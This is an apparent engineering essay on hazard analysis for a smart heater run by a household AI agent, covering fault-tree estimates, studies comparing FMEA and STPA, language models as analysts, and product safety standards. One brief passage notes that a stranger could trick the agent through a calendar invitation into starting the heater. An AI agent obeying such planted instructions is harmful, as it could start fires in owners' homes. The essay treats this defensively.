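Eight Sleep's beds had no local control, so their owners could not adjust them during the AWS outage. A heater needs at least an "off" button that works without any server. It also needs an automatic response for when nobody is in the room to press the button. One design requires a fresh message from the server every 15 minutes and stops heating when the messages stop. This protects against an outage but not against an attacker who controls the server, since the attacker can send the messages too. Local control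 can also let strangers in if the heater accepts commands from any device on the home network without a login, as the Yarbo mower did.

### An illustrative fire estimate

The fault tree for the towel fire joined its conditions with an AND gate. If the conditions are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The table does this for one winter and a fleet of 500,000 heaters, and all of its inputs are invented.

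| Step | Assumption | Number per season |
|---|---|---|
| Start commands | 240 for each heater | 120 million |
| Wrong starts with nobody there | 1 in 100,000 commands | 1,200 |
| Wrong starts with fabric close by | 2 percent | 24 |
| Fires if the cut-out nearly always opens in time | It misses 1 case in 1,000 | 0.024 |
| Fires if fabric ignites before the sensor warms | It misses 1 case in 10 | 2.4 |

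The 2 percent is higher than the one in 1,000 used for the hijacked vacuums because it includes curtains and clothes near the grille as well as cloth touching it.

The fleet would have one fire in about 42 winters at 0.024 fires a season, and two or three every winter at 2.4. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from where the cut-out sits relative to the fabric, since the heater, the agent and the homes are the same in both cases.

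The tree's OR gate, which joins welded contacts and cool air around the cut-out, shows why a more reliable cut-out would hardly help. Small probabilities joined by an OR gate roughly add:

1/150,000 + 1/10 ≈ 1/10

The welded contacts had their own row in the FMEA worksheet but contribute almost nothing to the combined fire risk. Even if a maker improved the plating, the rate would still be 2.4 fires a season.

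The higher estimate is probably too pessimistic. It implies that one unattended start in 500 causes a fire (2 percent times one in ten). If ordinary starts were equally dangerous, this fleet would cause 240,000 fires a season. CPSC's *Keep Warm and Safe This Winter* (2026) puts the annual average for all portable heaters in the United States at 1,600. People in the room prevent some fires by moving the towel or smelling smoke, but they would have to prevent more than 99 percent to explain the difference. More likely, much of the fabric "close by" is too far away to ignite.

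The estimate could also be too low, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that the conditions occur independently. A family that leaves in a hurry may both forget to update the calendar and drop wet clothes on the heater. If fabric is on the heater three times as often on such mornings, the estimate rises from 2.4 fires to 7.2.

### One flaw and 7,000 heaters

Suppose a flaw in the maker's server lets an attacker start 7,000 of the heaters at once while everyone is asleep. If 2 percent of them have fabric nearby, 140 will heat cloth. If the cut-out fails in one in ten of those cases, there will be 14 fires.

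If the season lasts 120 days, accidental wrong starts come to about ten a day across the fleet. They would never produce 7,000 in one night, which is almost six winters' worth. The AND gate still applies within each heater, where the probabilities for fabric and the cut-out combine as before. But the 7,000 starts share one cause, so their probabilities cannot be multiplied across heaters as if the starts were independent.

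If the attack has a chance q of happening in a given season, it adds 14 × q fires on average, which equals the 2.4 accidental fires when q is about one in six. An attack that bad every six years seems rather too frequent to expect. But if the same flaw reached all 500,000 heaters, an attack would cause 1,000 fires, and a chance of about 1 in 400 per season would match the accidental fires.

A common cause can also defeat two safeguards in the same heater. Suppose the maker adds a second cut-out near the bottom of the grille, and each misses one case in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss one case in 100. But a blanket may ignite in the middle of the grille before either gets hot, and two parts from one factory may share a defect. Engineers often allow for this with a factor β, the share of failures that have a common cause:

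P(both miss) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p at one in ten and β at a half, the probability that both cut-outs fail is 0.0525, or about one in 19. The second cut-out then lowers accidental fires from 2.4 to 1.3 a season, rather than to the 0.24 expected if the two failed independently. Placing the second cut-out where different fabrics burn matters more than buying a better part.

### Which input to test

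The model's rate of wrong starts has the widest range in the estimate. If the rate were 1 in 400, as guessed in the FMEA worksheet, the number of fires caused by the model's errors would rise from 2.4 to 600, so the maker needs to run the trials that measure it. But a tenfold improvement in the model would not reduce the 14 fires from the server flaw, because the attacker's commands do not pass through the model. If the cut-out misses one case in 1,000 instead of one in ten, both fire counts fall by a factor of 100.

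The cut-out's miss rate is also easier to measure. A laboratory can hang towels, blankets and curtains at different heights and distances, start the heater, and record whether the cut-out opens before the cloth chars. Thirty runs without a miss would show that the rate is probably below one in ten. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such runs with varied arrangements of cloth. At half an hour a run, ten heaters could complete them in roughly a week. The result stays valid until somebody changes the hardware.

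### Where the result falls on official scales

National authorities in the EU grade product risks using a grid in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024). They write a harm scenario of up to five steps, estimate a probability for each step, and multiply the probabilities. Because every extra step makes the result smaller, the regulation requires them to use the shortest path to harm. Severity runs from 1, an injury that needs first aid, to 4, one that is or could be fatal. At severity 4, the risk is serious if the chance of harm over one product's lifetime is above 1 in 10,000, high if it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, medium if it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and low below that.

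Grading the heater's risk requires a product lifetime and a death rate per fire. Butturini cites an industry estimate of ten years for fixed heaters. CPSC counts 70 deaths for every 1,600 portable-heater fires, or about 4 percent. An assessor could treat any house fire as potentially fatal or add death as a further step in the scenario. The table gives the grade for each approach.

| Case | Fires in ten seasons | Grade if every fire has severity 4 | Grade with death as a further step |
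|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out misses 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 | Low | Low |
| Cut-out misses 1 in 10 | 24 | High | Medium |
| The same, plus one attack on 7,000 heaters | 38 | High | Medium |
| The same, plus one attack on all 500,000 | 1,024 | Serious | High |

Changing the position of the cut-out moves the heater's grade from low to medium or high. The attack on 7,000 heaters does not change the grade, because the grid measures the chance of harm from a single product. Fourteen fires in one night count the same as 14 spread over a decade. In the last row, an attack with around 44 deaths would still be graded below "serious" on the less strict reading. A maker who uses the grid for connected products should also estimate the largest number of fires that one cause could start.

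Authorities can skip the risk calculation in some cases. The European Commission presumes a serious risk for electrical products with defective components that can lead to fire. A cut-out that meets its specification but is in the wrong place may not count as defective. But the presumption also covers severe hazards that consumers cannot reasonably protect themselves against, and an owner might argue that nobody can guard against an appliance starting unexpectedly.

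The American scheme has fewer grades. CPSC staff sort hazards into classes A, B and C, and class A includes those likely or very likely to cause death or grievous injury, according to JD Supra's *The Road to Recall*. The example heater's lifetime chance of accidentally killing someone is about 1 in 480,000 in the pessimistic case, which is hard to call likely. However, Keenan, Byers and Berglund (2025) explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that every class requires corrective action, so a lower class would not exempt the maker.

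The Vornado recall gives a better idea of what is tolerable in practice. Vornado received eight reports of fire among the 255,000 recalled heaters, which were sold over nearly 13 years. That is one report for every 32,000 heaters. The pessimistic estimate for the example heater is one fire for every 21,000 heaters over their lifetime. Some fires go unreported, so the two figures are roughly comparable, and a heater as bad as the pessimistic estimate could plausibly be recalled.

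### The case against strict limits

Every limit described here also blocks something useful. An agent that can only turn a heater off can't warm a house before a frail parent comes home from hospital. A two-hour limit on heating can leave a nursery cold. A robot too weak to hurt anyone can't help somebody up after a fall, and requiring a PIN to open a window can delay airing out a kitchen full of gas.

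People also get around limits that annoy them. When Google made a second login step compulsory for Nest accounts, one thermostat owner quoted in Trusted Reviews' *Google now requires two factor authentication for Nest devices* said he could replace his Nest with something less inconvenient. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent began with permission requests switched off. An owner who dislikes an off-only heater can buy an old one with a mechanical switch, leave the switch on and plug the heater into a smart plug. The agent can then start the heater at any hour, and the heater has no timer, no list and no record of who last operated it.

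This argument is strong against limits on commands but much weaker against limits on the heat itself. An infrared sensor that breaks the circuit when cloth is near the grille blocks very little heating that anyone wants. More heat is also not always safer in a nursery, as the deaths in Lee's report show.

A lower maximum power could address all three of the heater's hazards. Suppose the heater can run only a second element of 500 W unless someone has recently touched the controls. The towel that caused the grille to reach 300 °C above room temperature at 1,500 W would cause it to reach only 100 °C above at 500 W, which is too cool to char cotton. By Lee's calculation, 1,500 W can hold a bedroom of 800 cubic feet about 22 °C above its surroundings, so 500 W would hold it about 7 °C above. That is enough to keep a nursery at 20 °C if it would otherwise settle at 13 °C, but too little to make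 most rooms dangerously hot. The drawback is that rooms would warm more slowly, so the study might not be warm by nine unless the agent turns the heater on well before 8:30.

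## What comparisons of the methods have found

In the heater example, STPA identified the towel fire as a hazard and FMEA did not. This is weak evidence for STPA, because anyone who works through the example already knows about the towel. A fair test needs analysts who don't know the hazard in advance, and few researchers have run one.

The claim that STPA finds what FMEA misses is made much more often than it is tested. For example, Zhong and colleagues include a table that lists STPA as covering cyberattacks and interactions between systems, and FMEA as covering neither. They did not test this, and their paper proposes a method based on STPA.

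### Two analysts and one braking system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct comparison. It compares the two methods on a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA. Beer, who had 20 years' experience in industry, then applied FMEA without seeing Sulaman's results.

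STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. The paper reports that 13 hazards overlapped, with nine found only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. Its list of matches gives a slightly different count, because two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. The 13 matched FMEA entries therefore correspond to 11 STPA hazards, which leaves 11 found only by STPA. Counted this way, there were 30 distinct hazards, of which STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19.

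The paper's percentages imply that five of the 30 hazards involved interactions between components. STPA found all five and FMEA found three. This result comes closest to supporting the usual claim for STPA, but the difference is only two hazards. Neither method found any human errors, which the team attributes to how little the system involves the driver. A household heater would be a better test of whether the methods find human errors, because people do things like hang towels on heaters.

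The hazards each method missed don't fit the usual claim about their strengths very well. The STPA analysis missed a failed switch from automatic to manual braking, which Beer had rated as high as anything in the FMEA worksheet. It also missed an attacker posing as a sensor, although attacks are supposed to be a strength of STPA. FMEA missed three hazards in which the car brakes without needing to, much as the heater starts in an empty room. But the paper gives false brake activation as an example of a failure mode, so FMEA can cover such hazards. Beer either didn't list them or worded them too differently for the team to match.

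STPA explained causes better than FMEA did. The STPA results included missing or delayed messages for most hazards, while the FMEA results included communication errors for only some. The team attributes this difference to STPA's fixed prompts, such as "not provided" and "too late".

The team did not time the analyses closely but estimated that both took about the same time. Each method had only one analyst, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. Given the limited reliability that Hulme and colleagues measured, two analysts using the same method would probably have produced different lists too.

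### Students with a two-hour limit

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, used more participants and measured the time taken. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, applying them to different systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance). The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write safety requirements with it.

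| Method | Share of all requirements | Types of requirement covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The paper calls the first column "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers that a method finds. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no list of right answers, so they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The shares add up to 100 percent, so either no two methods found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or duplicates were counted separately. The column therefore compares only how many requirements each method produced, and readers can't use it to tell which method missed the fewest.

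The STPA groups used 116 of their 120 minutes on average, so some may have stopped because they ran out of time. Without the time limit, STPA would probably have taken longer and found more. Even so, the STPA groups wrote about 10 percent more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. All these averages come from only nine group reports, and the students had little experience with safety analysis.

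### Who makes the favourable claims

Sulaman and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people who had invented or helped develop STPA. In one, Fleming and colleagues found 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from both official analyses. Other engineers can check whether those requirements matter, regardless of who found them. But a team that analyses a system second and can read the first analysis has an advantage, whatever method it uses.

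A method can also produce a longer list of hazards because of its design. DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues' extension of STPA, found more hazards than the original, which they call unsurprising because it models more control actions. Some of the extra hazards found by a more detailed method may be trivial.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system is meant to do, and also favours STPA. Together, the studies support the modest claim that STPA and FMEA each find some hazards that the other misses.

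### The missing household test

None of these studies tested cross-layer failures in a household product. Researchers have mostly compared the methods on vehicles and industrial systems, including the autonomous mining operations in Lynas and Haight's *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. The closest household example is a box fan. Sulaman and colleagues describe how Yu and colleagues used it to compare two versions of FMEA with fault trees. That comparison did not include STPA, and a box fan has no network connection or AI model.

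*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that studies comparing methods are hard to run. It outlines one in which a control group uses ordinary STPA, another group uses an extended version, and researchers compare how many unsafe control actions and loss scenarios each group finds. That design would still give a higher score to a method that produces a longer list. A test on the heater should instead start with a list of known correct answers.

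Engineers who take no further part in the comparison could plant 30 hazards in a heater, its agent and its documents. Ten would be single broken parts, such as a welded relay. Ten would involve no broken part, like the towel fire, and ten would combine a fault with an otherwise tolerable condition, like the quilt over a heater whose cut-out has welded shut. The engineers would demonstrate each hazard in a laboratory beforehand to prevent later disputes about whether it is real. The set should favour neither method, because a list of mostly welded contacts would give FMEA an unfair advantage.

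Each team would have three people who together know heating hardware, electronics and software. The organisers would assign teams at random to FMEA, STPA or unstructured brainstorming and give each the same documents and two working days. Judges who don't know which method a team used would compare its results with the list. They should also send unlisted hazards to the laboratory before counting them as errors. In Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, experts judged that some apparent false alarms might be credible risks.

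A common rule of thumb gives the number of teams needed for each method:

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of scores between teams and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s is 15 percentage points and d is 20 points, each method needs nine teams. The 27 teams needed for three methods would spend about 1,300 person-hours on the analyses, less than one engineer works in a year.

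The same data could show whether combining methods helps. Dallat and Salmon found that individual analysts performed poorly, but their pooled results were much better. Suppose that each team has a 40 percent chance of finding any given hazard. Two independent teams using the same method would together find 64 percent of the hazards (1 − 0.6²). One FMEA team and one STPA team would have to find more than that to show that mixing methods helps. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA complement each other, but they had no second analyst for either method, so the extra hazards could have come from adding an analyst rather than a different method.

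### What HAZOP and SOTIF add

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to what a system should do to identify possible deviations. The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the heater, one deviation is "less heat leaves the grille than intended", which a towel over the grille could cause. An STPA control diagram has no line for heat escaping from the grille, so HAZOP can help find hazards that STPA might miss.

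But it would not prompt anyone to consider the owner's calendar. Zhong and colleagues add that different guide words sometimes produce the same deviation, which wastes time, and that HAZOP can't identify every combination of causes. According to Sulaman and colleagues, HAZOP usually takes a team of five or six people.

In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues adapted the guide words to find ethical hazards of assistive robots. In their version, EHAZOP, participants compare the robot's behaviour with what the user expects, asking, for example, what would happen if a function started earlier than expected or had the opposite effect. Five university researchers and 13 school pupils tried it in separate workshops on three functions: reminding someone to take medicine, suggesting exercise, and offering a video call to someone who seems lonely.

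The two workshops produced 16 entries, three of which describe hazards missing from BS 8611, the British guide to the ethics of robots. In one of the three, a user who keeps hearing that they seem lonely starts to doubt their own feelings. Neither workshop had time to cover all the guide words, and the study had no comparison group, so the team presents the method as a proof of concept.

User expectations also matter for physical harm. The owner hung a towel on a cold heater because they expected it to stay cold. Asking "What if heating starts earlier than the user expects?" leads an analyst to identify the towel fire more directly than asking about any failed part.

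The car industry's standard for harm that occurs without a fault is ISO 21448, which calls its approach "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers causes such as incomplete specifications, limits on what a system can perceive or do, and foreseeable misuse. The towel fire has all three: nobody specified when an unattended start is acceptable, the agent can't detect cloth, and people dry towels on heaters. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to heaters, but its categories would make it harder for a manufacturer to blame the fire on the owner.

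SOTIF still needs a method for finding the hazards, and engineers often use STPA. Zhong and colleagues describe an STPA analysis of adaptive cruise control that identified 33 unsafe control actions. Their method adds ratings for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved can still prevent harm). These ratings would help engineers rank the results, which STPA does not do. For example, a fire in an empty room would get the worst controllability rating, while an overheated nursery would get a better one if a parent is awake, because the parent can usually deal with it.

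### Language models as analysts

A manufacturer might save some of this labour by having a language model do the analysis. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 write an FMEA for each of six consumer products in November 2023. Thirteen product safety professionals then wrote 24 reviews of the FMEAs for fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds and dry erase boards. Nobody reviewed the sixth, which was for bath toys.

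The reviewers rated the lists of failure modes more highly than the scores. They rated the completeness of the failure modes as good or better in 79 percent of reviews, but rated the severity scores as poor or fair in 54 percent and the likelihood scores as poor or fair in about 70 percent. One reviewer noticed that the fire extinguisher analysis left out the pressure vessel. Others found causes and effects listed as failure modes. Some of the remedies were absurd, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use dry erase markers.

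The model is now three years old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. In Tsyganskiy's pilot, the best models of spring 2026 recognised nearly every hazard in a written request, so omissions like the pressure vessel are probably rarer now. Likelihood scores may not have improved as much, because even a better model lacks failure data for household agents if nobody has collected any.

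Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a newer model, to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

Reading the hazards takes far more effort. At two minutes each, an engineer would need about 39 hours to read all 1,159. Merging them is faster but can hide important differences. One of the 50 merged hazards covers trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", although the first could lead to habitat damage and the second to a hiker's death. The three hazards that the team analysed further concerned personalisation, monitoring and withdrawal of consent, not the danger to hikers. This was a demonstration, and the team did not compare the results with an expert's analysis.

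A list can also be long because it contains repetition. In *ARGOS* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the model physical facts. Their system uses expert-written rules to look up properties of the things mentioned in a request to a robot, then asks the model how up to three of them could interact. For a robot carrying hot soup near a playing child, it found that an emergency stop could spill the soup on the child. It then wrote a requirement to brake more gently when carrying something hot, whereas an analyst who considered only collisions would have asked for the hardest possible braking.

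The system expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios from this system and two simpler prompts. For uncovering rare risks, they gave the system 7.26 out of 10, a plain prompt 6.43, and a prompt that made the model reason step by step 5.29. They called many of the step-by-step answers "Correct Nonsense", and one of those answers repeated the risk of slipping six times.

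Another language model scored the scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the human raters did, and it slightly preferred the step-by-step answers to the plain ones. A manufacturer should therefore not rely on a second model to check the first. The full system's lead over the plain prompt is also uncertain. If each approach supplied 36 of the 108 scenarios, the gap of 0.83 could be chance, because scores within each group typically varied by more than two points. The scores also measure only the quality of the scenarios the system wrote, not the hazards it missed.

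*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* uses a smoke alarm example, worked by hand, to argue that a language model should propose hazards and an engineer should check each one against a model of the system. The engineer checks whether the components exist, whether the system can reach the proposed state, whether the chain of control is real, and whether the action breaks a safety constraint. In one hazard from the example, the alarm shows normal operation after a power cut before anything has confirmed that it can still detect smoke. The exercise includes no measurements, but the paper suggests useful ones for future tests, including how many known hazards a model finds and how long experts need to check its answers.

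The first check can reject real hazards. A heater maker's system model probably doesn't include curtains, so an engineer who rejected every hazard involving an unlisted component would reject a fire caused by the agent closing the curtains against the grille. When a plausible hazard involves an object missing from the diagram, the engineer should consider adding that object.

### One method or several

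A small manufacturer could reasonably use one method alone, because a second method repeats much of the first and two hurried analyses may be worse than one careful one. In the braking study, STPA found 22 hazards. Adding FMEA would have taken about as many hours again and found eight more, while adding STPA to FMEA would have found 11 more.

If the heater's maker can do only one new analysis, it should probably be STPA. Manufacturers have built heating elements, cut-outs and power cords for decades, so the maker may already have an FMEA for most of the parts, but remote commands from an agent are new. A company with a new motor or battery would have more reason to start with FMEA.

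Neither method came close to producing a complete list, even on a fairly simple braking system, which is the argument for combining them. The maker doesn't have to apply each method to the whole heater. The hours below are invented but plausible for a team that knows the methods.

| Work | People and time | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| STPA on every command the heater accepts | 3 people, 16 hours | 48 |
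| FMEA on the protective devices, relay and power cord | 2 people, 12 hours | 24 |
| HAZOP on heat and airflow, with towels and curtains in the room | 5 people, 4 hours | 20 |
| **Total** | | **92** |

A language model could add suggestions for a few dollars, and an engineer would need a day or two to check them. The team should write its own list first, because people who start from a long, fluent list may stop looking for what is missing.

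At $100 an hour, the 92 hours cost $9,200. For a company that sells 500,000 heaters, that is less than two cents per heater, so cost is not a good reason to skip a method. For a company that sells 2,000, the full set of methods costs $4.60 per heater and STPA alone costs $2.40.

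## What product safety standards cover

Whichever methods the maker uses, a laboratory will probably test a sample of the heater before the product goes on sale. The laboratory follows a product safety standard, a document that sets out the tests and limits a committee has agreed on. The sample passes if it stays within those limits, even if nobody has looked for hazards the committee missed.

Few standards cover all five of the heater's layers. The standards for heat and wiring contain the most direct fire tests, so they are the best place to look for coverage of the towel fire.

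### Breaking a heater on purpose

Most countries outside North America base their appliance tests on IEC 60335, a series from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 1 covers household appliances in general, and a second part for each type of product adds or changes tests. TUV NORD Baltik's *Test Report LVS EN 60335-2-30 (IEC 60335-2-30)* (2022) describes how a laboratory applied the room-heater part to a 700 W glass panel heater from AENO that takes commands from a phone over Wi-Fi. The laboratory tested one unit over six weeks and passed it.

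To test normal use, the laboratory ran the panel at 15 percent above its rated power until the temperatures settled, and checked that nothing got too hot. In the abnormal-operation tests, it tried to make the panel dangerous. It worked through a list of single faults, including a failed microprocessor, and bypassed the relay so that the panel heated constantly, as with the stuck relay in the FMEA worksheet. It also pushed the panel over onto felt, and exposed it to static discharges, radio fields and voltage surges while it was off or on standby to see whether interference could start it.

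The test closest to the towel fire also uses felt. The laboratory covered one half of the panel, then the other half, then all of it. The felt may get no more than 175 °C hotter than the room in the first hour, and no more than 150 °C hotter after that. The panel passed because its temperature sensors prevented overheating.

The tests mostly introduce one fault at a time, as an FMEA does. If an electronic circuit provides the protection, the laboratory repeats the test with a fault in that circuit. But it repeats the felt test with a mechanical cut-out bypassed only for heaters made for wardrobes. The quilt fire requires both a cover and a welded cut-out, so the tests for the example heater do not include it.

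### Software and remote commands

Appliance standards focus mostly on software that prevents danger. IEC 60730, the standard for automatic controls such as thermostats and timers, has three software classes. Class A software has no safety role, such as code that holds a room at 21 °C. Class B software prevents unsafe operation, for example by acting as a cut-out. An older edition of the appliance standard (IEC, 2001) describes Class C as software whose failure alone would result in a hazard. For classes B and C, the laboratory checks that the program can handle faults such as corrupted memory or a stopped clock, so a program that handles them would pass even if it heated an empty room.

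IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), an amendment to Part 1, refers to the 2022 edition of IEC 60730-1. The European version of that edition puts more emphasis on hazards in connected systems, according to SIQ's *New Edition of EN IEC 60730-1:2024 + A11:2025 Released* (2025).

The example heater's firmware would be class A, because the cut-out and tip-over switch work without it. TUV NORD Baltik marked the software check as not applicable to the AENO panel, presumably because its protective circuits also work without software.

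The panel's own controls had to take priority over the phone during remote operation. Two stricter rules require the user to set a running time before a remote start, and to switch the appliance to remote mode by hand. Neither rule applied to the panel, because the laboratory judged that the panel could run continuously, automatically and remotely without causing a hazard.

The rules are stricter for heaters with a visibly glowing element. They may not contain a thermostat, timer or similar device that switches the element on automatically, and their instructions must warn against adding one because of the fire risk. The committee therefore recognised the danger of an unattended start near fabric, but banned automatic switching for only this type of heater. If the example heater's element glowed, its schedule would probably break this rule.

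The sixth edition of Part 1 added security requirements in a new Annex U, which IEC (2020) describes as protection against unauthorised access and transmission failures. According to UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, the main requirements are that safe operation must not depend on remote communication and that the appliance must authenticate whoever sends it a command. The annex also covers downloaded software that affects safety. The 2025 amendment defines ways to keep safety software separate from other code, so that a bug in the Wi-Fi code cannot corrupt it. SIQ's *Issued Amendment IEC 60335-1:2020/A1:2025* (2026) also reports new requirements for remote communication over public networks.

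Annex U may still not apply to the example heater. The sixth edition works only with product parts written for it, and IEC (2021) lists a room-heater part from 2009 with amendments up to 2021. A draft of the next version was open for objections in Germany until 27 April 2026, according to VDE Verlag's *E DIN IEC 60335-2-30 VDE 0700-30:2026-03* (2026). Annex U also exempts any appliance that meets the rest of the standard without relying on software. The example heater could qualify for this exemption because its protection is hard-wired. In that case, the laboratory would not check who can switch it on.

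### Towels in the American standard

The main US standard for portable heaters is UL 1278, and its tests closely resemble the towel fire. Shenzhen SiCT Technology's *Test Report UL 1278* (2022) describes them for a small fan heater. The laboratory drapes the warmed-up heater in terry cloth, the fabric of bath towels. It then repeats the test from room temperature, as happens when an agent starts a cold heater with a towel on it. If partial draping does not cause the temperature control to cycle, the laboratory also covers three quarters, half and a quarter of the air inlet and outlet. In another test, a band of terry cloth hangs over the heater for up to seven hours.

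A heater passes if the cloth does not glow or burn and the heater emits no flame or molten metal, exposes no live parts and keeps its electrical insulation. The fan heater passed, and its surface stayed below 74 °C under the full drape. But it drew only 517 W, while the example heater produces almost three times as much heat.

UL 1278 also has a supplement for heaters that respond to wireless or remote commands. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) gives its date as September 2017 and its effective date as March 2019. Dyson responded by removing heating control from its US app. In *Heating control in the App*, Stuart (2021), a Dyson community manager, told owners to use the handheld remote instead and called the standard a government requirement. CPSC calls the standard voluntary, and cited it when Govee recalled its heaters over their wireless controls.

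If Dyson interpreted the supplement correctly, the example heater would fail UL 1278 because it accepts a remote "on" command at any hour. That would be the most direct protection any of these standards offers against the towel fire. But the supplement covers only the heater. An infrared hub, a small box that imitates handheld remotes, could let an agent use the command that Dyson still allows.

The latest changes concern other hazards. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2025), the revision of 29 May 2025 requires a tip-over switch on movable heaters rated below 208 V. The heating elements must stay off until the heater is back in its intended position. They may then come on again, as they already do in the example heater. With some exceptions, the plug must also be rated for at least 125 percent of the heater's current. For the example heater, that is 15.6 amperes,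 slightly above the rating of an ordinary American 15-ampere plug.

### The example heater on the test bench

The table treats the example heater as if the maker had built versions for both markets. The results are estimates because the heater is imaginary.

| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Relay bypassed (IEC 60335) | Pass: in open air, the grille settles about 115 °C above the room |
| Interference while the heater is off (IEC 60335) | Pass if the relay stays open |
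| Heater pushed over (both) | Pass: the tip-over switch cuts the power |
| Felt over each half, then the whole heater (IEC 60335) | Pass only if the cut-out opens in time in all three cases |
| Terry cloth over a cold heater (UL 1278) | Pass only if the cut-out opens before the cloth glows |
| Remote control (UL 1278 supplement) | Probably fail |
| Network security (IEC 60335, Annex U) | Probably exempt |

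The felt test is the hardest for this heater. At 15 percent above its rated power, the heater produces 1,725 W. With a towel that lowers G to 5 watts per degree, the grille would settle

1,725 / 5 = 345 °C

above the room, more than twice the limit for the felt. If covering one half of the heater left the cut-out cool, the heater would fail. In a certified heater, the towel fire therefore requires an arrangement of cloth that the laboratory did not try, such as a towel bunched against the bottom of the grille.

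In the terry cloth test, a technician starts the heater, and it responds as it would if an agent had started it. None of these tests includes an agent, and they don't cover what might cause one to start the heater at the wrong time, such as an out-of-date calendar, or how often that happens.

### Robots

Robot vacuum cleaners and mowers have their own parts of IEC 60335. ISO 13482 covers robots that serve, carry or physically assist people. It has fewer fixed tests than the heater standards and requires the maker to identify the robot's hazards, reduce them with measures such as protective stops and limits on speed and force, and show that the measures work. The 2014 edition lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, which is closer to the agent's mistake than anything in the heater standards. But it sets no numerical limit on how often a robot may make a wrong decision, and it does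 not apply to heaters.

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of analysis is inadequate for robots that take open-ended instructions, because analysts list hazards for functions they know in advance. In February 2026 they were still using the standard's 2014 edition. The revision extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots more generally, but makers still cannot use it to predict what owners will ask for.

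UL 3300 covers consumer, service and education robots, and deals mainly with fire, electric shock and moving parts. It was still an outline when CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) listed it among standards to build on. UL has since made it a full standard.

Humanoids fit these standards badly because many fall when they lose power. ISO's project on robots that must balance actively, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial machines, so it would not directly cover a robot in a kitchen. Sárosi found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Koetsier reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (October 2026) that humanoids could be working outside safety cages within 18 months, although standards for this were far from ready.

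### Networks

ETSI EN 303 645 (version 3.1.3, 2024) is a European baseline for the security of connected consumer products. It bans universal default passwords, requires a public way to report flaws, and covers secure updates and communication. The password rule should prevent weaknesses like Yarbo's shared root password.

One of its recommendations, that a device should keep working locally when it loses its network connection, is sensible for a lamp or a door lock but fits heaters poorly. The example heater meets this recommendation by continuing to follow its last command, as it did in the STPA scenario with the curtain. A tester could count this behavior as resilience even though a safety engineer would list it as a hazard.

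EN 18031, published in 2024, turns similar aims into requirements for radio equipment. Part 1 covers products that connect to the internet. The assessor decides whether a product needs each security mechanism, such as access control or secure updates, and whether the maker's version is adequate. A central aim is to protect networks from compromised devices, so the standard is not meant to address hazards such as a towel near the grille. For household robots, CPSC's 2021 list also includes CTA-2088.2, a cybersecurity baseline.

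These standards require a product to check whether the sender of a command has permission, and the household agent does. If a stranger tricks the agent with a calendar invitation, the heater still receives a correctly encrypted command from an authorised account. The heater maker can meet every access-control requirement without reducing that risk.

### Learned components

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in systems that affect safety, classifies the AI by its role. At level A, the AI is part of a safety function, such as a camera model that stops a robot before it hits someone. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can indirectly affect safety. At level D, it cannot affect safety because other measures separate it well enough.

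The towel fire shows that the household agent belongs in level C, because the agent decides when the cut-out has to work and whether anyone is there if it fails. A heater maker that wants to put the agent in level D and rely on the cut-out would need evidence that the cut-out responds in time to cloth anywhere on the grille.

TR 5469 gives guidance instead of requirements, so nobody can pass or fail it. ISO and IEC plan to turn that guidance into requirements in its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

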